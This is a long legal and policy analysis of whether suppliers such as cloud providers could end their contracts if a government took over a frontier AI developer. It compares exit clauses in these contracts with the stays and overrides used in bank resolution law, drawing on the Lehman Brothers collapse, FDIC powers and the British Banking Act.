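# Keeping Contracts in Force When a State Takes Over an AI Developer: Stays, Overrides and Continuity of Critical Services

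## Why a state takeover depends on contracts with other companies

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains the most capable AI models. It owns its model weights, the numbers produced by training that define the model, and it employs the people who know how to work with them. Other companies own much of what else it needs. Most developers rent the bulk of their computing capacity from cloud providers under multi-year contracts, and they license much of their software and data. Google is the main exception, because it builds its own data centres and designs its own chips.

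In a state takeover, a government gains control of a company by owning it, appointing its managers or giving it binding orders. A government that took over a typical AI developer could obtain the model weights the same day, but other companies would still own the data centres. The wording of the developer's contracts would determine whether those companies had to keep supplying it at the old price under its new controller. Without servers the model cannot run, and a developer that needs this much computing capacity cannot find a replacement supplier in a week.

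Bank regulators ran into the same difficulty after the 2008 financial crisis and wrote rules for it. No one appears to have published equivalent terms for AI developers, so the necessary terms have to be inferred from the banking rules, earlier takeovers of industrial companies, and the contract terms that developers have disclosed.

### Bank resolution in outline

Resolution is a special legal procedure in which a public body, called the resolution authority, takes control of a failing bank and keeps its vital functions running. In the United States the resolution authority is usually the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which also insures deposits, and in the United Kingdom it is the Bank of England. In ordinary insolvency, an administrator instead gathers the assets, sells them and pays the creditors in order of rank, which can take years. The customers of a large bank cannot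 wait that long to pay wages or rent.

*Planning to fail* (Smith, 2026) traces the British regime to the crisis of 2007–08, when the country had no such procedure and ministers saw no choice but to rescue banks with public money. Parliament passed a temporary act in 2008 and the Banking Act in 2009. In 2011 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, set an international standard.

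Smith, who runs the Bank of England's resolution work, describes three ways to deal with a failed bank. For the largest banks, with more than £40 billion in assets, the Bank of England would normally use a "bail-in", which turns debt the bank owes to investors into shares, so that the investors supply the new capital. Another option is to transfer all or part of the business to a private buyer or, if no buyer comes forward, to a bridge institution, a temporary company under public control. Small banks, with up to about £25 billion in assets, generally go through a modified insolvency that puts insured depositors first. For banks between those sizes, the Bank of England chooses bail-in or transfer case by case. A creditor who loses more than they would have in an insolvency is entitled to compensation.

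Smith concludes from the failure of Silicon Valley Bank's British arm in March 2023 that authorities may have only days to act. The Bank of England prepared an insolvency and a transfer at the same time. In the United States, the FDIC usually takes over a failed bank on Friday evening, and the branches open on Monday.

A bank needs more than capital to keep operating. It also needs data centres, software, access to payment systems and trading partners, and it gets each of these through a contract with another party, called a counterparty. Many of these contracts contain a termination right, which lets the counterparty end the contract early if the bank becomes insolvent or changes hands. Resolution is meant to save the bank, but it can look like either event. It could therefore prompt counterparties to end their contracts, as Lehman Brothers' trading partners did in 2008, and so cause the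 bank to fail. This is why the Bank of England's test of whether a large bank is ready for resolution covers more than adequate financial resources. The bank must also show that it can keep its business going through resolution and restructuring, and that it can communicate and coordinate while it does so.

A stay temporarily suspends a counterparty's right to terminate a contract, which gives regulators time to move contracts to a buyer or a bridge institution. An override permanently bars the counterparty from terminating because of the takeover, though it may still terminate for another reason, such as unpaid bills. Operational continuity is the ability to keep receiving the services that vital functions need during and after a resolution. Banks have to arrange for it beforehand, largely through the wording of their service contracts.

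A country's laws have limited force abroad, and a bank's contracts often fall under the law of another country. During the collapse of Credit Suisse in 2023, British officials prepared to give legal force in the United Kingdom to whatever the Swiss authorities did. The Swiss arranged a sale to UBS instead. Smith concludes that authorities must understand the legal recognition process in advance, because otherwise it can block the whole operation.

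These regimes do not cover AI developers, though they could in principle extend beyond banks. In 2014 Britain extended its own regime to central counterparties, the clearing houses that stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets. But resolution is designed for failing companies. Both its legitimacy and its compensation rule depend on that failure, since compensation is measured against what creditors would have received in an insolvency. A government might want control of an AI developer that is solvent and growing. The developer's suppliers would then have no looming loss to weigh against the inconvenience of staying, and the insolvency comparison would not sensibly measure what a takeover costs them.

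### What governments had done by December 2026

The United States has approached AI developers in two ways, through shares and through orders, and so far only the orders have given it any real control.

The federal government has taken stakes in 41 companies during Donald Trump's second term without congressional approval, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The largest is in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government agreed to take a 9.9% holding in exchange for $8.9 billion in funding it had granted but not yet paid. UA.News' *Trump considers US government acquisition of stake in chipmaker Nvidia* describes the holding as passive, which means the holder takes a share of the profits and leaves management alone. The "golden share" in US Steel gives the government more control, through a veto over some corporate decisions. By early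 December Trump was also weighing a stake in Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers depend on. That would make the government part-owner of a supplier and give it a different way to influence who gets computing power.

The government has discussed taking stakes in the developers themselves but has not taken any. In June 2026 a Reuters columnist described preliminary discussions in which officials explored whether AI companies might voluntarily cede shares, with the returns perhaps going to households. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then reportedly suggested a 5% stake, on condition that Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta give up similar ones. Those talks were at a very early stage and any deal would require action by Congress, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake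 in Firm* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House. When asked in the autumn about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump answered "I might", according to Stan's *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which cites an interview with *Time*. In the same interview he flatly rejected nationalizing the leading laboratories, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*.

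A 5% stake would not amount to a state takeover, but Senator Bernie Sanders's plan might. PYMNTS reported that in June he announced a bill under which the government would acquire half the stock of the largest AI companies, hold voting shares and receive equal representation on each board. He has separately proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. Neither proposal has become law.

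On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company could be sure of complying only by switching both models off for every customer. The directive, a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, relied on export control law, required a licence for any foreign access and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* called it the most significant US intervention in an AI company's operations up to then. Anthropic said it believed the cause was a narrow technique for getting round Fable's safeguards. The directive followed an earlier dispute over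 military uses of the company's models, which MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* recounts.

The episode lasted eighteen days. On 26 June Lutnick let approved organizations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the controls. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to disclose malicious use. The department kept the right to bring back the licence requirement, as Cyber Security News (2026) reported. An official on a White House AI task force has since said that the administration would probably use export controls again on a company that does not cooperate. Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* objects that no specific statute or set of rules limits such action.

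By the definition of a state takeover, this was a partial one. The government controlled one decision, about who could use two products, and left the rest of the company to its managers. No shares changed hands and no directors left. Yet the order took effect within hours, against a healthy company, and without the kind of procedure that applies to banks. Anyone planning only for takeovers by share purchase would not have anticipated it.

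Other governments are also getting involved in AI development, mostly through funding. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) notes that India may take a small stake in the developer Sarvam AI in return for public support, and that Gulf states are building AI through sovereign wealth funds. But no country appears to have a law that sets out how the state would take over an AI developer. The American bills circulating in early December cover safety standards, independent evaluation, incident reports and a "kill switch" that would let companies stop their own systems. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports no consensus on which of these could reach a final text, and the accord that AI company heads signed with Trump in September is voluntary.

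### Proposals for public control of AI developers

Calls for public control of AI companies have multiplied. Ackerman (2026) demands outright public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, and Kim surveys non-voting public shares and government vetoes in *Why we need a TVA for AI*. Few people have worked out how public control would be carried out.

The fullest plan for a state takeover is New Consensus' *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, a think tank's proposal for what to do if the AI boom ends in a crash. It borrows heavily from bank resolution. A council of regulators would designate technology companies as systemically important, based on factors such as their size and how hard their services are to replace. If one of them failed, a new agency, "FDIC-Tech", would seize it, remove its management and run it as a bridge entity. A failed AI laboratory would become a public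 research institute modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, and a failed cloud provider would become a public computing utility. Levies on advanced chips and large training runs, along with premiums from the designated companies, would fund the plan.

The New Consensus plan would let the agency override any contractual duty to destroy data or weights on insolvency, which resembles the override in banking. Designated companies would also have to keep technical documentation, plans to maintain their services, and code in escrow, held by a neutral third party. Kalash likewise recommends escrow, and continuity duties for critical public-sector uses, wherever a state gives a developer money or computing power. These measures protect the developer's customers, but none of them binds its suppliers, and the New Consensus plan does not address a supplier's right to end its contract.

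That gap would matter more for an AI developer than the plan allows for. New Consensus would have the president use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to allocate a failing company's "compute resources" to the new agency. If the developer rents its computing power, those resources are largely promises from a cloud provider, which may be solvent and so beyond the agency's reach. The plan would also wipe out shareholders and impose heavy losses on unsecured creditors. Yet New Consensus complains that cloud and chip companies invest in the developers that buy from them. A cloud provider could therefore lose both its investment and much of what the developer owes it in unpaid bills, and then have to decide whether to keep the servers running. The plan's formula for pricing a seized company counts physical assets, proven intellectual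 property and debts, but not the right to use someone else's data centre.

Some AI governance researchers predict "soft nationalization", in which the US government tightens its control over AI developers gradually rather than seizing them all at once. It would do so through reporting duties, security rules, board seats, a say in who runs the company, and perhaps central allocation of computing power. These researchers consider full public ownership unlikely because the companies are so large, legal and political resistance would be fierce, and milder measures would meet most national security aims. Critics reply that these obstacles matter only while officials regard AI as an ordinary industry, and that a government alarmed about superintelligence would find a way around them. Neither side discusses suppliers. Both treat computing power as something for the state to ration, without addressing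 what happens to the leases a developer already holds or whether a cloud provider may leave once a government appointee becomes chief executive.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers an extreme case, a single government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive tasks. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether such a project is wise and offers seven recommendations to make it less dangerous. These include protocols for pausing development, a board with binding authority and a team to monitor risk, but none concerns suppliers. A footnote discusses the Defense Production Act, under which the government might compel companies to accept contracts and control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. Full use of these powers could give the project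 a monopoly on large-scale computing without nationalizing any company, though the paper notes that their feasibility is disputed, especially without the backing of Congress or the courts.

Even if such an order held up, the project would need more than capacity. Hastings-Woodhouse wants data centres to have no outside network connection and the president to be able to halt a training run through a designated person on site. In a rented data centre, both measures would need the owner's consent, an existing contract clause that allows them, or a further order.

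## Exit clauses and the kinds of takeover that trigger them

A supplier's right to leave after a state takeover depends on how its exit clause defines the trigger and on the legal form of the takeover. Lawyers usually write these clauses for customers that go bankrupt or are bought by a competitor. A government that appoints a manager or takes a single share does neither, so the clause may not cover its takeover, or may cover it unintentionally.

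The published terms of large cloud providers show what such clauses look like. Frontier developers negotiate their own contracts, so these terms show only the wording a provider starts from.

### Clauses that name an event

A change-of-control clause gives a party rights when the other party's owner or controller changes. A typical one would read: "The Supplier may terminate this Agreement if any person acquires more than half of the voting shares in the Customer." Some versions are much milder. An older edition of Google Cloud's standard terms required only written notice within 30 days after the change. Redress Compliance's *Google Cloud assignment and change of control clause* (2026) describes the same requirement in the current terms, with an exemption for internal restructuring.

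The effect of such a clause depends on how control is defined. Google Cloud defines it as more than 50% of the votes or equity. Other contracts define it as the power to appoint most of the directors. American securities rules define it more broadly, as the power to direct the company's management and policies, whether through shares, by contract or otherwise. A government can meet one of these definitions without meeting the others.

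An anti-assignment clause forbids transferring the contract to another company without consent: "The Customer may not transfer this Agreement without the Supplier's prior written consent." Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has such a clause and treats any transfer that breaks it as void, so the contract stays with the old company. The clause is strictly a barrier to transfer, but a forbidden transfer may also be a breach that entitles the supplier to terminate. AWS itself may transfer the agreement without consent when it merges or sells its business.

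An ipso facto clause allows one party to terminate because the other has entered insolvency or a similar procedure, even if it has paid every bill. A typical clause reads: "The Supplier may terminate this Agreement if the Customer becomes insolvent or enters bankruptcy, administration or a similar proceeding." AWS may suspend service immediately on this kind of ground, and may terminate if the customer has not fixed the problem within 30 days. For a developer whose model runs on AWS servers, suspension does the same damage on the first day as termination.

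How a clause measures insolvency can matter even to a thriving company. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) attributes $72.4 billion of it to convertible notes and similar instruments. These became worth more as the company's valuation rose, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss under accounting rules. Under a clause that simply compared liabilities with assets, that increase could have counted as a step towards insolvency, even though Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments.

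A cross-default clause allows termination because of a default elsewhere: "The Supplier may terminate this Agreement if the Customer or any affiliate fails to repay a debt of more than $50 million when due." A takeover can trigger such a clause indirectly. Bonds with low credit ratings often let their holders demand early repayment after a change of control. If enough holders do so and the company cannot pay in time, it defaults, and its suppliers can then terminate under a clause that does not mention takeovers. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, according to the newsletter thezvi, so their holders may well have this right. Anthropic probably has enough cash to repay them, but a developer with less money might not.

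### Clauses that allow exit at a convenient moment

A termination-for-convenience clause lets a party end the contract without any triggering event. "Either party may terminate this Agreement for any reason on 90 days' written notice" is a common form, and AWS has set its standard notice period at 30 days. A supplier that dislikes its customer's new controller can use this clause without giving its reason, so an override that blocks termination only on particular grounds achieves little.

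A material adverse change clause permits exit after a serious deterioration in the other party's position: "The Supplier may terminate this Agreement if any event materially harms the Customer's business or its ability to perform." Suppliers would find it hard to use after a takeover, because Delaware's courts, which hear many of the large American corporate disputes, have generally demanded a severe and lasting decline, and a government owner may well make the developer more likely to pay its bills. A supplier that helped to cause the decline would be in an even weaker position. In October 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld an order that made the data company Verisk complete a $2.35 billion purchase. Verisk had argued that a condition of the deal had failed, but the lower court found that Verisk itself had caused the failure, according to Legal 500. That case concerned a merger, but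 a developer could make a similar argument against a cloud provider that slowed its service and then cited the developer's troubles.

An illegality or regulatory-change clause releases a party that can no longer perform lawfully: "The Supplier may end the Services if a change in law makes it unlawful to provide them." The published AWS version is broader, allowing immediate termination to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities", which need not have the force of law. Governments do make requests of AI developers. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) reports, citing a source familiar with the matter, that in June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. The AWS wording is not limited to the customer's own government, so a rival state could also make a request.

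The clause AWS invokes also affects whether a developer can retrieve its model weights. When AWS ends an agreement for convenience, the customer has 30 days to retrieve its data, provided it has paid what it owes. The customer has no such period when AWS terminates for cause or to comply with a government request. If a state took over a developer whose only copy of the weights was on AWS servers, the state could therefore lose its contractual right to retrieve them.

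### Six forms of takeover

A government can gain influence over a company in at least six legal forms, and they change different things.

- In a minority stake, the state acquires less than half of the shares and votes. On its own this gives no control, so it marks the lower boundary of a state takeover. A "golden share" like the one in US Steel adds a veto.
- In a majority share transfer, more than half of the shares and votes pass to the state. The company remains the same legal person with the same contracts.
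- In the acquisition of a controlling vote, the state gains a majority of the votes, or the right to choose most of the directors, without a matching share of the profits.
- In a transfer of the business, the assets, staff and contracts move to a new state-owned company, and the old company stays behind with whatever is left.
- With an appointed administrator, the state gives its own nominee the powers of the managers while the shareholders keep their shares, as authorities in Germany and the Netherlands have done at industrial companies.
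- With binding orders, the owners and managers stay in place and the state tells them what to do. The US directive to Anthropic in June 2026 took this form.

Bank resolution uses only part of this range. The Treasury's *Banking Act 2009 Special Resolution Regime Code of Practice* (2025) lists five options: bail-in, transfer to a private buyer, transfer to a bridge entity, transfer to an asset management vehicle, and temporary public ownership. The bridge entity corresponds to a transfer of the business, and temporary public ownership to a majority share transfer. None of the five consists of giving orders to managers who stay in their posts.

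The table assumes that the developer is solvent and that its contract with the supplier contains a typical version of each clause. "Possible" means that the takeover does not trigger the clause directly but could lead to something that does.

| Form of takeover | Change of control | Anti-assignment | Ipso facto | Cross-default | Convenience | Material adverse change | Illegality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
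| Minority stake | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | Unlikely |
| Majority share transfer | Yes | Usually no | No | Possible | Yes | Unlikely | Possible |
| Controlling vote | Depends on definition | No | No | Possible | Yes | Unlikely | Possible |
| Transfer of the business | Depends on definition | Yes | Possible | Possible | Yes | Possible | Possible |
| Appointed administrator | Usually no | No | Unclear | Possible | Yes | Possible | Possible |
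| Binding orders | Usually no | No | No | Unlikely | Yes | Possible | Likely |

### Why some of the answers are surprising

A government that buys every share in a developer will usually not breach an anti-assignment clause, because the developer is still the party to the contract and has transferred nothing. This is the normal reading for ordinary service contracts, though courts have treated some software and patent licences differently. Redress Compliance, by contrast, reads Google's terms as counting a sale of shares as a transfer that needs consent. That seems doubtful, because Google's terms cover share purchases in a separate clause that requires only notice after the event. That clause would serve little purpose if every such purchase already needed Google's consent.

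Redress Compliance is more reliable on sales of assets, which do need the supplier's consent. The consultancy warns that suppliers commonly make consent conditional on higher prices. It sells negotiating advice to Google's customers and so has an interest in making the risk look large, but the incentive is real, because a supplier that can veto the transfer may prefer to stay and charge more rather than leave.

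Moving the business to a new state-owned company also puts the old company's contracts at risk. The old company's owners have not changed, so a change-of-control clause that counts only votes and equity does not apply, although broader clauses also cover a sale of substantially all the assets. But AWS may suspend a customer that has "ceased to operate in the ordinary course", which fairly describes a company that has just lost its whole business. The new company would have no contract, because the transfer was void, and the supplier could suspend the contract that the old company still held.

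A state can sometimes avoid the need for consent by taking the steps in a particular order. Google Cloud let a customer assign its contract without consent to an affiliate, meaning a company under common control, if the affiliate agreed in writing to the terms and the customer gave notice. If a state bought more than half of the developer's shares before setting up its new company, it could argue that the developer and the new company were affiliates and move the contract without consent. It would need consent if it transferred the business first. The published AWS terms contain no such exception for customers.

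An appointed administrator produces the least certain answers in the table. The shareholders keep all their votes and equity, so there is no change of control under a definition like Google's. Under the wider test, based on the power to direct management, control clearly has changed. The answer in the ipso facto column is even less certain. The AWS terms refer to "bankruptcy, reorganization, liquidation, dissolution or similar proceeding". Courts tend to read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it, and a government's appointment of an administrator to a healthy company for national security reasons does not much resemble a bankruptcy. Yet insolvency administrators have similar powers, and AWS needs only to "reasonably determine" that the ground exists, so it could suspend services before any dispute over the clause is resolved.

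Binding orders most naturally trigger the illegality clause, and can do so even if the government never meant to drive a supplier away. A cloud company that hosted the two restricted Anthropic models for its own customers might reasonably have feared that the June directive's penalties would reach it too, and AWS may suspend service if a customer's use could expose AWS to liability. A government that wants the servers to keep running would have to reassure the supplier while it threatens the developer.

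### A 5% stake and a 50% stake

The 5% stake that OpenAI reportedly discussed with the Trump administration would not trigger any exit clause that names a specific event. Ziady values the stake at about $42.6 billion, and the plan was for a fund like Alaska's, which invests oil revenue and pays dividends. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which holds no more than 10% of any listed company, is an ordinary investor, and its purchases are not generally regarded as takeovers.

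In other American deals, the government's stake has come with rights to buy more shares. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* describes the Pentagon's agreement with the rare-earth company MP Materials, which gave the Pentagon an effective 15% stake and made it the largest shareholder. The Pentagon also received a ten-year warrant, a right to buy further shares at a price fixed in advance. The Intel deal contains something close to a change-of-control clause in the government's favour, which lets it buy another 5% of the company if Intel gives up majority control of its chip manufacturing. A supplier's change-of-control clause that counts warrants as already exercised would be triggered earlier than one that counts only issued shares.

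Senator Sanders's bill comes much closer to control, yet it could fall outside the usual definitions. It would collect 50% stakes through a one-time tax, payable in stock, on companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue. A seven-member commission would manage the shares and use the votes to block harmful decisions and press for helpful ones, according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026). A stake of exactly half would not trigger an exit clause like Google's, which requires more than 50%. Nor would it trigger a clause based on who appoints a majority of the directors, since the government would have only equal representation on each board.

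In practice, half of the votes is usually enough to win. At a company with a single class of shares, a holder with exactly half can pass an ordinary resolution if just one other share goes unvoted. It can also block any resolution. A supplier might therefore reasonably regard that holder as a new controller, even if it does not meet the definition of control in the supplier's contract.

Who holds the shares also matters. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* reports that Trump's officials disagree about what to do with any AI shares the government might obtain. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, favours investment accounts for American children, while Lutnick prefers a sovereign wealth fund. If a fund held half the shares, one body would cast all of their votes. If the same shares were spread across millions of accounts, they might give nobody control, depending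 on who voted them. TAG24 gives the Sanders bill virtually no chance of passing, so the bill is useful here as a test of the definitions.

### Anthropic's single Class F share

Anthropic, which listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, separates votes from ownership almost completely. Public investors buy Class A shares with one vote each, while Google and Amazon have Class N shares, which generally carry no votes. The seven co-founders act through Founder LLC, which holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. A Class T share allows the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, to elect and remove most of the directors. Neither of these two shares carries any economic rights, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

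The Class F share keeps its 50.1% of the votes when Anthropic issues new shares because its weight adjusts, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four of the seven can usually decide. If they cannot form a majority, the share's votes generally follow the split among Class A holders. The founders' own investments are far smaller. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* calculates that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owns about 3.2% of Class A after the listing, and that the other founders hold similar amounts.

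Suppose a new law made Founder LLC hand its share to the government. No claim on profits would move, and the same investors would still own every other share. But the government would win ordinary shareholder votes, including elections for the directors whom the trust does not choose. This would probably be a change of control under the published Google definition, because the government would hold more than half of the votes. It would not be one under a contract that defines control as the power to appoint most of the directors, because the trust would keep that power.

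If the government took the Class T share instead, both answers would be reversed, because it would choose most of the board but have no vote on ordinary matters and no equity. Under Nasdaq's test, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" because the trust can elect a majority of directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. The Class F share may also be a route to control of the board, since Thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. A new holder of the Class T share would have limited control, because directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains.

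The government might be able to change who controls Anthropic without acquiring any shares. Binding orders on how four founders vote would let it direct the Class F share while Founder LLC remained the registered owner. Only a clause that covers indirect control would then apply. A rule that forced five founders out of the company could also end the founders' voting control about eighteen months later. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a period of 450 days begins, after which Anthropic buys the share back for nothing. This would trigger a clause that covers the existing controller's loss of control, but not one that requires someone else to gain it.

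The same structure limits the control that comes with a large purchase of ordinary shares. If Sanders's transfer took half of the Class A shares and left the rest of the structure unchanged, the public fund would own a large part of Anthropic but have only about 25% of the ordinary votes. Without its promised board seats, it would not have much say.

### Which triggers a stay would have to cover

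A stay that suspends termination rights only after an insolvency event would have suited the American rescues of General Motors, Chrysler and the insurer AIG, which were all in financial trouble when the government stepped in. It would have been no use in the Intel and MP Materials deals, because SAN notes that neither company was in danger of collapse and the government bought stakes for strategic reasons. A takeover of a leading AI developer would probably resemble these later deals or the June directive. The developer's suppliers would then rely on change-of-control, illegality or convenience clauses, which an insolvency stay would not suspend.

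Widening the stay to changes of control would help with a share transfer, but under the common definitions it would still miss an administrator or binding orders, because neither moves votes or equity. Defining control as the power to direct management would cover the administrator, and perhaps sweeping orders, but would lead to disputes over how much direction is enough. A simpler trigger is the government's own act, whether a purchase, appointment, transfer or order. That would cover all six forms of takeover, whatever the developer's finances or share structure. The supplier could still terminate on 30 days' notice without giving a reason, unless the stay suspended that right too.

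## Stays and overrides in bank resolution law

When Lehman Brothers, then one of the largest American investment banks, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, it had more than 900,000 derivatives transactions, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a currency. Its counterparties ended most of them within two months. Regulators have since designed stays and overrides largely to prevent another mass termination of this kind.

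### How Lehman lost its contracts

Fleming and Sarkar, in *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers*, explain why the parent company's bankruptcy let so many counterparties terminate their derivatives contracts. Lehman's subsidiaries had signed the contracts, but the parent had guaranteed almost all of them, and under the standard agreement a guarantor's bankruptcy counted as a default. The counterparties of Lehman Brothers Special Financing, a subsidiary that traded derivatives, could therefore terminate from 15 September, although it did not file for bankruptcy until 3 October. Bankruptcy normally freezes creditors' rights through an "automatic stay", but Congress had exempted derivatives. By 13 November, 733,000 transactions had ended, and about 80% of Special Financing's counterparties had terminated within five weeks.

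Counterparties that owed Lehman money typically did not terminate, because they would then have had to pay at once. Many also stopped making their regular payments, citing Lehman's default. Lehman therefore collected slowly on these contracts, while it lost others quickly. By July 2009 it had reached a final settlement on only 6% of its master agreements, the framework contracts that each covered many transactions, and by September 2010 on 46%.

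Estimates of the value lost differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Shortly before the collapse, Lehman put the net value of its derivatives at about $22.2 billion, according to Hedge Fund Law Report. In December 2008 Alvarez & Marsal, the firm managing the bankrupt company, estimated that the hasty filing had cost creditors up to $75 billion. Mr Marsal said that a few more weeks would have let Lehman transfer or unwind most of its trades, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by Naked Capitalism (2008). The court-appointed examiner, Anton Valukas, also reported a figure of up to $75 billion in 2010. According to Fleming and Sarkar's summary of his report, the loss included 70% of derivatives receivables worth $48 billion. The $48 billion presumably leaves out what Lehman owed to others, which would explain why it exceeds the $22.2 billion net value.

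Lower estimates of Lehman's derivatives losses rest on later court cases, in which judges rejected some of the counterparties' claims. In 2013 GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reported two experts' view that part of the apparent loss arose because counterparties had at first overstated their claims. Fleming and Sarkar also record the view that Lehman had no substantial losses on its derivatives. In a 2019 post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, Denison, Fleming and Sarkar estimated that the whole bankruptcy destroyed $46 billion to $63 billion of value, but gave no separate figure for derivatives. The largest item was $23 billion from broken relationships with companies that used Lehman to sell their shares.

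The derivatives industry's trade association, ISDA, said in 2010 that counterparties had closed out their trades smoothly. Das, in *In the Matter of Lehman Brothers*, disputes this, citing problems with settlement, documents and collateral. Both can be partly right, since counterparties left easily but Lehman struggled to settle afterwards. The loss on derivatives alone could be anywhere from very little to tens of billions of dollars. The speed of the exits is much better established, and it left Lehman no time to sell the contracts as a package.

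### Two devices for two kinds of contract

In the United States, the FDIC has been able since 1989 to hold a failed bank's financial contracts in place briefly while it looks for a buyer. Lehman was an investment bank and went through ordinary bankruptcy, where no such power existed. Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010, gives the FDIC similar powers over other failing financial companies when their bankruptcy would endanger the financial system.

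Financial contracts, which include derivatives, securities trades and repurchase agreements (short-term loans secured on securities), are subject to a short stay. Under Title II, as published on the US government's GovInfo site, a counterparty may not terminate because of the takeover until 5 p.m. Eastern time on the next business day. If the FDIC transfers the contract to a sound institution and gives notice before then, the counterparty permanently loses the right to terminate on that ground. If the FDIC leaves the contract behind, the counterparty may terminate after the deadline. The stay is short because prices move, and a dealer that does not know whether its swap still exists cannot tell whether it needs to buy a replacement.

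For ordinary contracts, such as leases and software services, the law uses an override, which lets the FDIC enforce the contract despite any clause that allows termination because of insolvency, the FDIC's appointment or the exercise of its powers. Because a transfer is an exercise of those powers, the override should defeat change-of-control and anti-assignment clauses as well as ipso facto clauses. The Federal Deposit Insurance Act, which covers ordinary banks, contains nearly the same wording in the U.S. Code. Both laws exclude directors' and officers' insurance policies and the bonds that insure financial institutions against losses such as employee fraud.

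Both laws also contain a rule that is broader than either device. For 90 days after the FDIC becomes receiver, nobody may use "any right or power to terminate" an ordinary contract without the FDIC's consent. The rule is not limited to terminations caused by the takeover, so on its plain wording it also stops a supplier from ending a contract on 30 days' notice without a reason, which an override limited to particular grounds would allow. The rule also forbids a counterparty to "affect any contractual rights" of the failed company, which probably prevents a cloud provider from suspending service under its standard terms.

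### A weekend failure, hour by hour

Suppose the FDIC takes over a bank at 6 p.m. on a Friday. The bank rents servers under a contract with an ipso facto clause and has 300 swaps with one dealer.

- On Friday at 6 p.m. the FDIC becomes receiver. The server company can no longer rely on its ipso facto clause and cannot terminate on any other ground without the FDIC's consent. The dealer must wait until 5 p.m. on Monday. Until then, or until it hears of a transfer, it does not have to make payments due under the swaps.
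- On Saturday FDIC staff sort the financial contracts by counterparty, while possible buyers examine the bank's books. The servers keep running.
- On Sunday at 9 p.m. the FDIC transfers the business to a buyer or a bridge bank and notifies the dealer. From that moment the dealer cannot end the swaps because of the failure.
- On Monday at 9 a.m. the branches open under the new owner, which pays the server company the contract price.
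- On Monday at 5 p.m. any dealer whose swaps the FDIC left behind may terminate them. If the New York Stock Exchange or the Federal Reserve Bank of New York is closed that Monday, the deadline moves to the next business day.
- About three months later the 90-day rule expires. The server company may again leave for other reasons, but it still cannot cite the takeover.

Taking over a bank on a Friday gives the FDIC almost three days to find a buyer, compared with less than 24 hours if it acted on a Tuesday evening. The 90-day rule also has a weakness. It protects contracts to which the failed company "is a party", so a supplier could argue that it stops applying once the contract belongs to the bridge bank. The ban on citing the takeover would remain the more dependable protection.

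### Differences between the American, British and European laws

American law distinguishes between a receiver, which winds up a failed bank, and a conservator, which runs a troubled bank in the hope of saving it. The appointment of a conservator never entitles a counterparty to end a financial contract, so no time-limited stay is needed. During the first 45 days of a conservatorship, a counterparty needs the FDIC's consent to terminate an ordinary contract, compared with the first 90 days of a receivership. A conservator is the nearest American banking equivalent to the administrator appointed in an industrial takeover, because both take over management while the company continues to exist.

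Title II also deals with the problem of the parent guarantee at Lehman. When a holding company fails, cross-default clauses may give its subsidiaries' counterparties a right to terminate even though the subsidiaries are healthy. The FDIC can in effect override these clauses and keep the contracts in force if it transfers the parent's guarantee, with the assets and liabilities that support it, to a bridge company or a sound buyer. Under its rule (FDIC, 2012), it must do so within the same one-business-day deadline or otherwise give the counterparties adequate protection.

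Section 22 of Britain's Banking Act 2009 initially let the authorities choose whether an instrument transferring a bank's shares would require counterparties to disregard the transfer when deciding if a default had occurred. Section 48Z, in force since January 2015, made this the normal rule. Part 1 of the Act, *Special Resolution Regime*, now requires counterparties to disregard official measures taken in relation to the bank or its group, as long as the bank continues to perform its main obligations. The Bank of England may exempt a particular contract from this rule, according to *Amendments of the Banking Act 2009 and related provision*.

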